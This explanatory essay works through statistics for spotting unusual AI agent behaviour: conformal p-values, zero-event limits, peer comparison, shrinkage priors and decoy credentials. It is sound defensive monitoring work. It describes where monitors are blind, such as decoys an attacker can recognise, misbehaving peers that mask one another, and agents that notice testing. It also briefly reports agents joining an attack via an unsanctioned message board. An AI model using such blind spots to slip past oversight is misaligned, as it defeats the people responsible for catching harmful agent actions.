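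The survey's main finding was that 46% of respondents called themselves "not at all effective" at establishing what is normal for AI agents. Geller (2026), in *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents*, describes this group as unable to establish safe baselines. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* reports that about two in five respondents rated their organisations very or extremely effective. Only about 14% fell in between, which is strange for a new and difficult practice. Perhaps some respondents were thinking of agents that repeat one narrow job, and others of general assistants.

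Roughly half of the survey's respondents maintain baselines for agents, which is consistent with 54% claiming at least some effectiveness. But 87% described behavioural baselining as mostly or comprehensively in operation, while only 76.2% reported baselines for user sign-ins. If everyone answered both questions, at least one respondent in ten considers baselining at least mostly in operation without covering sign-ins.

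About 72% also said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities, such as service accounts and agents, than from people. Yet baselines for agents, service accounts and software integrations were each less common than baselines for user sign-ins. A service account that runs the same backup every night is easier to monitor than a person, which may partly explain this mismatch. IT Brew also reports that 43.6% had difficulty defining normal agent behaviour, though this figure probably comes from a different question. The answers about which baselines exist seem more reliable than the self-ratings, and they suggest that about half of these large organisations have no baseline for agents.

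According to Help Net Security, a software company's security chief gave the example of AI activity that might last just 30 seconds on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that software can create and delete on demand. The security team may see the network traffic but not know which agent produced it, especially if another process created the agent for a single job. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) cautions that the network address may not reliably identify an agent instance either.

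In that situation the team cannot add the session to any history, whichever unit it prefers. Patricia Titus, a security officer at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that companies should start by listing their agents and giving each an owner who helps define what is normal. The software that launches an agent can record the instance, its parent, the account, the configuration version, the user and the task before the agent first acts. Few organisations seem to have records this complete. In a survey by the security company Salt Labs that ITPro also covers, only 12.5% of respondents could consistently trace an agent's path from the initial instruction to the outcome.

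## What a handful of sessions can establish

Suppose the company keeps complete records, and a new expense agent finishes its first day with 25 sessions, all apparently harmless. Those sessions are enough to set a threshold with a false alarm rate of about 4%, but the company's reviewers can handle at most 0.4%. However good the anomaly scores are, setting a threshold for a lower rate than 4% requires assumptions about behaviour the agent has not yet shown.

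### Ranking a new session against the old ones

A p-value is the probability that a harmless session would score at least as high as the one observed. The safest way to calculate it uses only the order of the scores. The company sets aside a calibration set, which consists of past sessions it believes were harmless, and compares each new session with them. If the set contains n sessions:

p = (1 + number of calibration sessions that scored at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

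If two of the 25 old sessions scored at least as high as the new one, p is 3/26, or about 12%. Statisticians call this a conformal p-value. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) recommends it as a replacement for thresholds chosen by intuition.

The formula relies on the fact that if the new session is harmless and nothing sets it apart from the 25 old ones, each of the 26 is equally likely to have the highest score. The new session therefore has a 1 in 26 chance of scoring highest. This holds whatever the scores measure, but a poor scoring method will rank many bad sessions among the ordinary ones.

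The formula also can't produce a p-value below 1/(n + 1), which is 3.8% after 25 sessions. An agent that emailed the payroll to a stranger would get this minimum, and so might one that read just one more record than in any earlier session.

If each of the 400 agents had 25 past sessions and the monitor raised an alert at every new maximum, the company would get about 385 alerts a day, nearly ten times its review budget. All 385 would have the same p-value, 3.8%, so the company couldn't use p-values to pick out the worst 40. Adding each session to the calibration set as the agent works would make new maximums rarer over time. But each agent would still set five or six new maximums after its first session, about half of them on its first day, and the fleet would produce about 155 alerts a day.

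| False alarm rate | Calibration sessions needed | Time for one agent | Time for the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8% | 25 | 1 day | 4 minutes |
| 0.4% | 249 | 10 days | 36 minutes |
| 0.008% | 12,499 | 500 days | 1.25 days |

The last column shows why borrowing sessions from other agents is appealing, but this helps only if those agents behave alike. *How Many Categories Are Enough?* (2026) starts from the same floor and also uses data from related categories.

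A single agent needs more sessions than the table suggests, because the company can't calibrate on the sessions it used to build the baseline. A baseline fits those sessions unusually well, so new harmless sessions would look odd by comparison. If the company built the baseline from the expense agent's first 100 sessions and calibrated on the next 249, the threshold would be ready for session 350, the agent's last. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe how to save data by building the baseline several times, each time leaving out a different group of sessions and scoring only that group. Every session then counts towards calibration, but the guarantee becomes approximate.

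### Lucky and unlucky calibration sets

Even with 249 calibration sessions, the 0.4% rate holds only on average. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that someone with an "unlucky" calibration set can repeatedly get too many false alarms. If an agent's first 249 sessions happened to be unusually quiet, their maximum would be low and later sessions would keep exceeding it.

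If sessions are independent, about one agent in seven would have an actual false alarm rate above 0.8%, twice the target. This matters less to a company with 400 separate calibration sets than to one with a single set, because agents with high and low rates balance out and the total stays near 40 alerts a day. But a few agents would produce a large share of the alerts, and reviewers might wrongly conclude that those agents were misbehaving.

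Bates and colleagues also develop p-values with a stronger guarantee, which holds for a chosen share of calibration sets instead of only on average, but requires more data. Even if the company alerted only on new maximums, it would need about 750 sessions to be 95% sure that one agent's false alarm rate is at most 0.4%. Collecting those sessions would take 30 days, more than twice the agent's life.

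According to *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025), bad sessions hidden in the calibration set tend to make conformal p-values too cautious. Suppose one of the 25 sessions was a theft with a very high score. A second theft with a slightly lower score would get a p-value of at least 2/26, or 7.7%, and would not set a new maximum. At the fleet's base rate, only about one first-day record in 400 contains a bad session, but if an agent has misbehaved from the start, its whole calibration set would consist of bad sessions.

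### When the order of sessions matters

The symmetry behind the p-value requires sessions to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. If the 25 old sessions were shuffled with a harmless new one, nobody should be able to tell from the scores which came last.

Agents can easily break this assumption. Suppose the expense agent processes only the sales department's claims on Monday, then starts on the legal department's claims, which have more receipts, on Tuesday. All 25 of Tuesday's sessions could score above Monday's maximum, and the monitor would raise 25 false alerts instead of the roughly one that the formula predicts. A month-end rush or a software update could do the same. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that data recorded over time naturally depend on what came before. As a rough check, the company can compare morning scores with afternoon scores, but 25 sessions would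 reveal only large differences.

The company could also give less weight to sessions that no longer resemble current work. Each session then counts towards the p-value in proportion to its weight, and the floor becomes the new session's weight divided by the total weight. In the earlier example, the agent's instructions change after 350 sessions. If each old session counts as a fifth of a new one, the floor after another 25 sessions is 1/(70 + 25 + 1), or about 1%. Without the discount it would be 0.27%, but that figure would rely on many out-of-date sessions.

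*Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) analyses this trade-off. The weights come from a classifier that learns to distinguish old data from new, and the p-values are valid only if the weights are right. A day after a change, the classifier would have only 25 new sessions to learn from, so the company could not trust the weights much.

### The rule of three

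The company can also use its 25 sessions to estimate how often the agent performs a particular action. Suppose the agent has not opened the travel-insurance folder in any of them. If the true chance of opening it in a session is q, the chance that the agent never opens it in 25 sessions is (1 − q)^25. This falls to 5% when q is about 11%, so if q were any higher, it would be quite surprising that the agent never opened the folder.

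The rule of three is a convenient approximation: if something has not happened in n trials, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. With 25 sessions the rule gives 12%, close to the exact 11%. So the agent may have a legitimate reason to open the insurance folder as often as three times a day. The company would need about 750 sessions without the action to bring the limit down to 0.4%.

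The same limit applies to harm. If reviewers had checked all 350 sessions an agent had ever run and found nothing wrong, its true rate of bad sessions could still be 0.86%, which is 86 times the fleet's base rate.

The rule requires independent trials with a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* explains. If the 25 sessions were five batches of five near-identical claims, the company would have closer to five independent trials, and the exact limit for five is 45%.

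The rule of three also assumes that the folder was chosen in advance, whereas a monitor picks folders out because they are new. Suppose the agent has legitimate uses for 20 folders and opens each in 12% of its sessions. If it opens them independently, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the 20 will be missing from the first 25 sessions. The monitor would treat that folder as suspicious when the agent first opened it. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) proposes intervals that allow for this kind of selection and do not widen as the number of possible events grows.

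A 12% limit is a worst case, so it makes a poor estimate. If the company assigned 12% to each of ten unseen actions, it would expect more than one of them per session on average, even though none had occurred in 25 sessions. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* similarly criticises the rule because its pessimism compounds when people combine probabilities.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and to start from what one already knows. Even supposedly neutral starting points give different estimates. If the company starts by treating every probability from 0% to 100% as equally likely, its estimate after 25 sessions is 3.7%. Another standard neutral choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 1.9%. If experience with similar agents suggests about 1%, and the company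 gives that experience the weight of 100 sessions, the estimate is 0.8%. With so few sessions, the result depends mainly on the starting point, so the company needs a good reason for the one it chooses.

### The chance that the next action is new

A monitor that flags new actions also needs to know how often harmless work will produce one. The 25 sessions contain 1,000 actions. Suppose the company sorts these into types, such as "read a receipt" or "look up a hotel rate", and finds 12 types that occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next action will be of a new type is:

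number of types seen exactly once / number of actions = 12 / 1,000 = 1.2%

This works because each of the 1,000 actions can be treated as a new observation and compared with the other 999. Exactly 12 would be of a new type, because their types occurred only once.

*On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* (McAllester and Schapire) says that Alan Turing developed the Good-Turing method while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War. German operators had to choose three-letter sequences from a book, and they tended to reuse some entries, perhaps because the book fell open at certain pages. Turing wanted to know how likely it was that the current sequence had been used before. *STADS* (2018) applied the estimate to security testing, in which a program receives a stream of generated inputs. The estimate gives the chance that the next input will reveal something new, which helps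 testers judge the remaining risk when they stop.

The expense agent takes 40 actions per session, so at a rate of 1.2% per action, about 38% of sessions would contain at least one new type if actions were independent. Across a fleet of such agents, that is about 3,800 sessions a day. For new actions to appear in only 0.4% of sessions, the rate per action would have to be about 0.01%, or one type seen once in 10,000 actions, which would take an agent 250 sessions.

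The 1.2% figure is also uncertain. McAllester and Schapire show that the estimate's bias is at most 0.1 percentage points for 1,000 independent actions, but a single estimate can be off by much more. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61/n to 0.62/n, or a root-mean-square error of roughly 2.5 percentage points for 1,000 actions. The error should be smaller for an agent that mostly repeats a small set of actions, because the worst case involves a great many rare ones.

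Repetition causes a larger problem for the Good-Turing estimate. Suppose the agent makes every call twice, first to check that it will work and then to carry it out. No type would occur exactly once, so the estimate would be zero even if the agent used new tools every hour. *Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) constructs a sequence that tends to repeat its last item, in which the true chance of something new is at least 75% but the Good-Turing estimate is at most 25%. The paper's correction compares each item only with items some distance away from it.

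For agents, a natural version compares each session with the other 24. Suppose five of the 25 sessions contain a type of action that appears in no other session. We would then estimate that 20% of sessions will contain a new type of action. This is lower than 38% because new actions bunch together, for instance when the agent gets an unusual claim. It is still about 2,000 sessions a day across the fleet, so new actions alone can't trigger alerts on an agent's second day. The monitor could instead count them as one part of the anomaly score.

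### Reaching past the data

The company could try to get below the 3.8% floor by assuming how the scores the agent has not yet produced will be distributed. Many monitors assume a normal distribution, or bell curve, which gives a harmless session a 0.4% chance of scoring more than 2.65 standard deviations above the average. With that threshold, an expense agent that averages six employee records per session, with a standard deviation of two, would trigger an alert at 12.

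If the company estimates both numbers from 25 sessions, errors in those estimates will raise the false alarm rate to about 0.8%, even if the scores are normally distributed. It can correct this by moving the cut-off to about 2.95 standard deviations.

It's much harder to correct for assuming the wrong distribution. Thursday's session, with 14 records, was four standard deviations above the average. A normal distribution would produce a value that high about once in 32,000 sessions. A gamma distribution with the same average and standard deviation has a somewhat longer upper tail and would exceed 14 about once in 900 sessions. If every agent's count followed the gamma distribution, a threshold of 14 would produce about 11 false alerts a day across the fleet instead of one every three days. The company could rarely tell the two distributions apart from 25 sessions, because they differ most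 at high counts, where it has no data.

In *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017) accept assumptions like normality for data from extremely controlled environments but not from open ones. Only an agent with one narrow job is likely to work in anything close to such a controlled environment.

Their alternative comes from flood defence. In 1953 a storm in the North Sea overwhelmed the Dutch dikes and killed more than 1,800 people, and statisticians then had to find a height that waves would almost never exceed. Extreme value theory gave them a way to do this, because the upper tails of very different distributions have similar shapes. Siffer and colleagues take a starting level t that about 2% of scores exceed, and fit a curve called a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which those scores, the peaks, exceed t. The threshold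 for a false alarm rate q is then:

threshold = t + (σ / γ) × ((q × n / N)^(−γ) − 1)

Here n is the number of past scores and N is the number of peaks. The fitted value σ sets the scale of the tail and γ sets its shape. The table uses invented values of t = 10 and σ = 2, with 1,000 sessions and 20 peaks.

| Shape of the tail | Threshold for 0.4% | Threshold for 0.008% |
|---|---|---|
| γ = −0.2, so scores have an upper limit | 12.8 | 16.7 |
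| γ = 0, an exponential tail | 13.2 | 21.0 |
| γ = 0.3, a heavy tail | 14.1 | 38.3 |

With 20 peaks, an estimate of γ is typically off by about 0.2, so the company could not rule out any of the three rows. That uncertainty hardly matters at 0.4%, but at 0.008% the threshold could be 17 or 38.

Siffer and colleagues generally start with about 1,000 scores and warn that the fit is likely to fail if there are too few peaks. The open-source library streamad includes a version of their method that starts with 300 scores by default, with more than 100 recommended. If peaks are the top 2% of scores, 300 sessions contain six, and 25 sessions will usually contain one or none. *Flexible Extreme Value Inference And Hill Plots* (2015) states that a Pareto tail is unlikely to be visible in fewer than about 30 observations unless the data follow that distribution exactly.

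In one test, Siffer and colleagues measured network traffic every 50 milliseconds and detected 86% of malicious flows, with a false alarm rate below 4%. They could collect a thousand measurements in 50 seconds, but an expense agent would need 40 days to complete a thousand sessions. With that many sessions, ranking alone could set a 0.1% threshold. Extreme value theory is therefore of little use for a single short-lived agent, although it could help set a 0.008% threshold for a large group of similar agents.

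Siffer and colleagues assume that scores are independent and come from a distribution that does not change, which may not hold if the company scores actions instead of sessions. The agent has taken 1,000 actions by the end of its first day, but twenty high-scoring ones could all belong to two odd sessions and so provide little information about other sessions. *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) found that ignoring such dependence leads to systematic overestimates of extreme values when tails are heavy. The company would then set its threshold too high and miss bad sessions.

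Hennhöfer and Preisach examine two other ways to get p-values below the 3.8% floor, one of which adds randomness. When a session scores higher than all 25 old ones, the monitor draws its p-value at random between zero and 3.8% and raises an alert if the result is 0.4% or less. This keeps the false alarm rate at 0.4%, but the monitor would flag only about one in ten bad sessions, even among the most extreme.

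The other method, which they prefer, fits a smooth curve to the old scores. In their tests, it recovered detections that ranking had missed. But they acknowledge that it loses the guarantee for small samples. With 25 sessions, the p-value of an extreme score would depend mostly on the curve the company chose.

### Checks that need no history

The company can also base rules on the agent's job instead of its past behaviour. These rules apply in full from the first session.

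| Check | How the company sets it for an expense agent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Permission limits | The agent can read claims and receipts but can't change bank details | Misuse of access the agent needs |
| Forbidden resources | Any attempt to open the payroll database raises an alert | Harm through resources not on the list |
| Spending caps | Limits per payment and per day, taken from the travel policy | A forged receipt for an ordinary amount |
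| Planted decoys | Fake passwords and files that no task requires | An agent that never comes across a decoy |

Permission limits and spending caps can stop an action before it does harm, so they are worth having even if nobody reads the alerts. The company should set them before the agent starts. If it set the spending cap at the largest payment in the first 25 sessions, the next session would have about a 3.8% chance of exceeding the cap even if the agent's behaviour had not changed.

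Decoys can reveal misuse that the company did not foresee in detail. Security teams call them honeytokens, and *PHANTOM* (2026) argues that touching one is an unambiguous violation because it has no legitimate purpose. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives a simple formula for their chance of working. If an attacker can see m real passwords and k decoys, can't tell them apart and picks one at random, the chance of detection is:

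k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

where β is the chance that the alarm fails. Suppose the expense agent can see three real passwords. Three decoys would give a 50% chance of detection with a perfect alarm, and 12 would give 80%. An attacker who tried several passwords would be more likely to hit a decoy.

The chance that an attacker tries a decoy password can fall sharply if they recognise the real one, for example because it appears in the agent's instructions. *PHANTOM* warns that decoys made from templates are also easy to spot, since real passwords and account names reflect the organisation that uses them. A fake cloud account with a generic username and the default region may pass an automated check but look fake to a skilled attacker.

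Agents are also more likely to make harmless contact with decoys than *PHANTOM* suggests. An agent asked to find a missing receipt may read every file in a folder, including a fake one. The company could ignore reads and raise an alert only when an agent tries to use a fake password or sends it somewhere. It can test that rule on the whole fleet. If 37,500 harmless sessions, or just under four days of work, passed without a false alert, the rule of three would put the false alarm rate below 0.008%.

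## Borrowing a baseline from similar agents

The company could test its decoy rule on the whole fleet because using a fake password means the same thing whichever agent does it. But reading 14 files may be routine for an agent that audits accounts and alarming for one that answers questions about holiday allowances. Before the company uses other agents' sessions as a baseline for a new agent, it has to find agents that do similar work and decide how quickly the new agent's own record should replace theirs. It also needs a way to notice if the whole group starts to misbehave.

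### Peer group analysis of card accounts

*Statistical Fraud Detection* (Bolton and Hand, 2002) explains that a fraud monitor can take its baseline for normal behaviour from an account's own past or from similar accounts. A year earlier, Bolton and Hand had proposed peer group analysis, which compares each card account with the accounts that have behaved most like it.

In *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group analysis*, Weston, Adams and colleagues (2007) tested the method on four months of data from about 4,000 accounts. They split the first three months into eight segments and described each segment with three numbers: the average payment, the number of payments, and how widely the customer spread them across types of shop. This gave each account 24 numbers, and its peers were the accounts whose numbers were closest to its own.

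Every midnight in the fourth month, they calculated the same three numbers over the previous seven days. They measured each account's distance from the average of its 100 closest active peers, using the same kind of distance as IDES. This method compares an account with its peers' activity in the same week, whereas IDES compared a session with the user's own past.

Comparing an agent with its peers cancels out changes that affect them all. Suppose a company's 20 expense agents usually read six employee records per session, with a standard deviation of two, but all read about 11 at the end of a quarter. Each agent is then 2.5 standard deviations above its own usual level but close to its peers.

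Criminals defrauded about 6% of the accounts in the test month. Weston and colleagues also ran a version that treated every other account as a peer, to check that they were not just finding accounts that were unusual for the whole population. They concluded that some accounts change in similar enough ways for fraud to stand out, and that the method can find frauds that look ordinary compared with the whole population.

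These were established accounts, though, each with more than 80 payments and three months free of fraud. A new account has no history that can be used to find its nearest neighbours. Weston and colleagues note that peers are sometimes known in advance, for example when employees share a job description. The equivalent for a new agent is a shared configuration and type of task. *Fault mining using peer group analysis* (Weston, Adams and colleagues, 2012) later proposed the method for finding faults in large collections of devices. Such collections resemble a fleet of agents more than card accounts do.

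Some accounts have no good peers. Weston and colleagues measure the quality of a peer group by how closely its members' behaviour has matched the account's over time. The company could do the same after an agent's first few days. The expense agents would probably match one another well, but two general-purpose assistants with identical configurations might have little in common if one works for lawyers and the other for engineers.

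An agent's age can matter too. Bolton and Hand observe that people with their first credit card usually start cautiously, while people moving a debt from another card do not. An agent may also behave differently at first, perhaps by reading a lot of background files, so the company could compare an agent's first day with other agents' first days. It replaces its 20 expense agents every 14 days, so each cycle yields 500 first-day sessions.

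### Different peers for different activities

Agents that use the same programs may not open the same folders, so one peer group may not suit every feature. In 2016, Turcotte, Moore and colleagues avoided fixed groups in *Poisson Factorization for Peer-Based Anomaly Detection* by adapting film-recommendation software, which predicts what a customer will watch from the choices of people with similar tastes. They predicted which computers a user would log in to, and used a separate model to predict which programs the user would run.

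The model gives each user a short list of hidden scores, θ, and each computer a matching list, β. It expects the number of logins to follow a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent events, with this average:

expected count = θ₁β₁ + θ₂β₂ + … + θₖβₖ

For agents, one hidden score might represent expense work and another payroll work. Suppose an expense agent's scores are 3 and 0.01, and the payroll folder's are 0 and 2. The model predicts that the agent will open the folder 3 × 0 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 times a day on average, which means about a 2% chance of opening it at least once on a given day. For a payroll agent with scores of 0.01 and 3, the prediction is six times a day. Fitting the model to the logs produces the scores, so nobody has to define the groups.

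Turcotte and colleagues trained on a month of logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States and tested on another. During the test month, a red team, which attacks an organisation's systems to test their security, compromised 91 users' credentials. The researchers ranked users by how surprising their activity was. The login model covered 9,232 users and 12,750 computers.

| Users at the top of the list | Compromised users found from logins | Found from programs run | Found from both |
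|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| 50 | 17 | 3 | 9 |
| 100 | 25 | 4 | 22 |

A random choice of 100 users would have included about one compromised user, so finding 25 is a good result. But the model missed nearly three-quarters of the compromised users. About 1% of all users were compromised, which is a far higher base rate than the fleet's. If one session in 10,000 were bad and the detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, only about one alert in 300 would be real.

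Adding the programs made the login ranking worse. Turcotte and colleagues averaged the p-values for logins and programs, which gave weak and strong evidence equal weight. *Multi-Dimensional Anomalous Entity Detection via Poisson Tensor Factorization* instead models several aspects of each login together, and reports better detection of red-team activity on another Los Alamos dataset. *Graph link prediction in computer networks using Poisson matrix factorisation* (2020) also reports improvements over the standard model.

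The results are less encouraging for agents with short histories. Turcotte and colleagues removed any user who had not appeared in the training month, so they did not test the model on new users. Among the users they kept, the model's predictions were much worse for the least active. They proposed using what the model learns from everyone as a starting point for each individual's profile, as shrinkage does.

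### A count model with a starting point

Shrinkage estimates an agent's normal behaviour as a weighted mix of its own record and its peer group's. *Bayesian anomaly detection methods for social networks* (Heard, Weston and colleagues, 2010) applies this to counts of phone calls and other contacts. Its model starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what is plausible before any data arrive, and updates it after each period. When the next count is observed, the model calculates the probability of a count at least as extreme.

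They tried it on simulated records of 400 mobile phones over ten days. Dividing each day into five gave them only 50 periods, so they built the priors from averages and variances across all the phones. For individual phones, they used a simpler version that recorded only whether a phone was active in each period. The model flagged the most phones, eight, at the start of the eighth day. All eight were on a list of suspects that other researchers had drawn up using the full ten days.

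This was a small test on invented data, and the priors included calls from the suspicious days. Heard and colleagues report similar results with priors that contained almost no information, so the overlap probably mattered little. A bigger concern for agents is that six of the eight phones belonged to three people who had each switched phones shortly before. The invented company replaces agents every day, so its monitor would have to recognise such handovers as routine.

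The other dataset, which recorded contacts between people in news stories, shows what can go wrong without a good prior. A server failure interrupted the record for two weeks near the end of the first month. With so little data and an uninformative prior, the model treated the interruption as normal and flagged the period after it. It identified the interruption correctly only when Heard and colleagues reanalysed the whole record at the end. Records from similar news services could have supplied a prior that led the model to treat a sudden silence as anomalous from the start.

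They flagged p-values below 5% and suggested setting the threshold as high as the follow-up work allows. *An overview and perspective on social network monitoring* (2016) argues that 5% would wrongly flag many pairs of people in a large network. It would also give the fleet's reviewers too many alerts, so the example below uses 0.4%.

### Shrinkage step by step

Suppose a group of agents in the fleet answers employees' questions about company policy. The average number of files read per session varies from agent to agent, following a gamma distribution (a flexible curve for positive numbers) with shape a = 8 and rate b = 2. The distribution's mean is a/b = 4, and its variance is a/b² = 2.

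A new agent joins the group and reads six files in its first three sessions. Let λ be its true average. If the number of reads in a session follows a Poisson distribution, the calculation has three steps:

1. Before the first session, the plausibility of each value of λ is proportional to λ^(a − 1) × e^(−bλ).
2. The probability of S reads in n sessions is proportional to λ^S × e^(−nλ).
3. Multiplying these gives λ^(a + S − 1) × e^(−(b + n)λ), which is another gamma distribution, with shape a + S and rate b + n.

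The new shape is 8 + 6 = 14 and the new rate is 2 + 3 = 5, so the estimate is:

(a + S) / (b + n) = 14 / 5 = 2.8

The same estimate can be written as a weighted average. The agent's own mean of 2 gets a weight of n/(b + n), or 60%, and the group's mean of 4 gets the other 40%. The peers' evidence therefore counts as much as b sessions of the agent's own, which is two in this case. After 25 sessions, the agent's own mean has a weight of 93%.

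An alert level also has to allow for uncertainty about λ. Averaging the Poisson distribution over all plausible values of λ gives a negative binomial distribution, which has a longer upper tail. With A and B as the current shape and rate, the probabilities for the next session are:

P(0) = (B / (B + 1))^A

P(k) = P(k − 1) × (A + k − 1) / (k × (B + 1))

Before the first session, A is 8 and B is 2. The chance of no reads is (2/3)^8, or 3.9%, and the chance of one is 3.9% × 8/3, or 10.4%. The chances of 0 through 12 reads add up to 99.63%, so alerting at 13 or more gives a false alarm rate of 0.37%, compared with 0.74% for alerting at 12 or more.

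| What the company uses | Expected reads | Alert level | False alarm rate according to the model | Rate with a level one lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peers only | 4 | 13 | 0.37% | 0.74% |
| Peers and three sessions | 2.8 | 10 | 0.23% | 0.61% |
| The agent's mean of 2, treated as exact | 2 | 8 | 0.11% | 0.45% |

The last row has the lowest alert level and a false alarm rate of only 0.11%, but that rate assumes the agent's true average is exactly 2, which three sessions cannot establish. Under the fuller model, which allows for higher averages, 1.6% of harmless sessions would have eight or more reads, 14 times the rate in that row. If the agent goes on averaging two reads, the fuller model also reaches an alert level of eight, but only after 12 sessions, or about half a day's work.

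Ranking alone could not give a p-value below 25% after three sessions. The model's p-value is far lower because it depends on the assumptions that the new agent belongs with its peers and that its counts follow a Poisson distribution. Heard and colleagues found that simple distributions like this fit poorly when many periods have no activity, so they modelled whether there was any activity separately from how much there was.

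Mixed work causes a similar difficulty. An agent that averages four reads in every session would reach 13 in about 0.03% of sessions. If half its sessions are simple questions averaging one read and half are complicated ones averaging seven, its overall average is still four, but it would reach 13 in about 1.4% of sessions. Before using the alert level, the company should therefore compare how often the model predicts such high counts with how often they occurred in the group's past sessions.

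### Estimating the prior from the fleet

The values 8 and 2 have to come from somewhere. Suppose the company has records of 40 earlier agents from this group, with 350 sessions each. It calculates each agent's average number of reads, then the mean m and variance v of those 40 averages. Part of v is chance, because even identical agents would have slightly different averages. For Poisson counts, that part is m/n, where n is the number of sessions per agent. What remains is the real variation between agents:

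variation between agents = v − m/n

rate b = m / variation between agents

shape a = m × b

If m is 4 and v is 2.01, chance accounts for 0.01 and the real variation is 2. That gives b = 2 and a = 8.

Subtracting chance variation matters more when records are short. With three sessions per agent, chance would add 1.33 to v, bringing it to about 3.33. A company that didn't subtract the 1.33 would get b = 1.2 and give the peers too little weight.

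The prior counts as only two sessions even though it comes from 14,000. More sessions would give a more precise group average, but that average would still be a limited guide to any one agent because the agents differ. If the agents were more alike, with a variance between them of 0.2, the prior would count as 20 sessions. A narrow group of similar agents therefore gives a new agent a more useful baseline than a large, varied group.

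With records of only 20 agents, the estimated variance would typically be off by almost 40%. This error matters little at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, because even tripling the true variance from 1 to 3 would raise the appropriate alert level for the first session only from 12 to 14.

### Using test runs before deployment

If a new configuration has no peers in service, the company can run it on test tasks before release and use those runs as the prior. Reviewers have time to check test runs properly, and the tasks can include work that the agent might not receive for weeks, such as month-end claims.

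But the agent may behave differently in use than in testing. Developers tend to write clear requests and supply tidy files, while employees ask vague questions and leave documents in the wrong folders. A simulated tool may never time out, so the agent never has to repeat a call. The test tasks may also include too few long jobs, or the model may detect from them that it is being tested.

Earlier versions can help the company correct for this. Suppose the new version averages three file reads in tests, and earlier versions read a third more files in use than in tests. The best guess for the new version in use is four. If guesses corrected this way have typically been off by 30%, the standard deviation of the guess is 1.2 and its variance is 1.44. The formula for b gives 4/1.44, or about 2.8.

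In this example, all the test runs together are therefore worth about three live sessions, even if the company performs thousands. They are enough to set a sensible level for the first morning, and the agent's own record would outweigh them by lunchtime. Treating 1,000 test runs as 1,000 live sessions would be a serious mistake, because the monitor would still rely mainly on the test runs when the company replaced the agent.

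### Uneven false alarm rates

Even a well-estimated prior controls the false alert rate only on average across the group. With the first-session alert threshold of 13, an agent whose true average is four would raise a false alert in 0.03% of sessions, but one whose true average is eight would raise one in 6.4%. About one agent in 100 in this group averages more than eight.

The problem is worse if the company pools agents with different jobs. Suppose 40 of the fleet's 400 agents do heavy-duty work and cause all 40 of the daily false alarms. Together they run 1,000 sessions a day, so their false alarm rate is 4%, compared with 0.4% for the whole fleet. Each causes one false alarm a day on average, so reviewers may learn to dismiss alerts about them.

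The other 360 agents raise no false alerts, which probably means their threshold is too high. In the table, both groups' reads follow Poisson distributions, and a theft adds ten reads to a normal session.

| Invented fleet | 360 ordinary agents | 40 heavy-duty agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average reads per session | 4 | 12 |
| With one shared alert level of 19: | | |
| False alerts a day | Almost none | 37 |
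| Thefts detected | 2% | 85% |
| With levels of 11 and 23: | | |
| False alerts a day | 26 | 3 |
| Thefts detected | 98% | 42% |

If thefts are equally likely in any session, the shared level catches about 10% of them and the separate levels catch about 93%, with fewer false alerts. Separate levels make detection worse for heavy-duty agents, though, because ten extra reads are harder to spot among 12 than among four. Bolton and Hand likewise note that fraud thresholds may have to depend on the type of account.

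Shrinkage would partly correct a bad grouping. If a heavy-duty agent joined the policy group by mistake and averaged 12 reads, its estimate would rise from 4 to 8.8 after three sessions and 11.4 after 25. The false alerts would become rarer within a day. But alerts would also become rarer if the agent were copying files it did not need, because a demanding job and steady misbehaviour can produce the same read counts.

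The company should therefore compare each session with the agent's updated baseline, and the agent's average with the prior. Under the prior, only about one agent in 20,000 would average 12 reads or more, so somebody should find out why this one does, even if none of its recent sessions looks unusual for it.

### When copies fail together

All these methods rely on most of an agent's peers behaving well. Weston and colleagues describe two ways a few fraudulent accounts can spoil a peer group. They can widen its range so that another fraud no longer stands out (masking), or pull its average towards themselves until a genuine customer looks odd (swamping).

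Their remedy is to exclude accounts that are currently far from their own peers. They keep the 75% of each peer group's members that are closest to their own peers. This makes sense if criminals defraud only a small share of accounts at a time.

If bad sessions occurred independently among the 20 expense agents, two agents would have a bad session on the same day less than once in two years. But copies of one model often have the same weaknesses. A planted instruction that fools one copy will probably fool others that read the same document, and a faulty update reaches them all at once. Agents can also influence one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents using an unsanctioned message board joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

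The table shows how a peer comparison changes as more agents misbehave. Well-behaved expense agents read about six employee records, misbehaving ones about 14, and the standard deviation within each group is two.

| Share of peers misbehaving | Peer average | Peer standard deviation | Distance of an agent that reads 14 | Distance of an agent that reads 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
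| 10% | 6.8 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| 25% | 8.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 10.0 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 13.2 | 3.1 | 0.3 | 2.3 |

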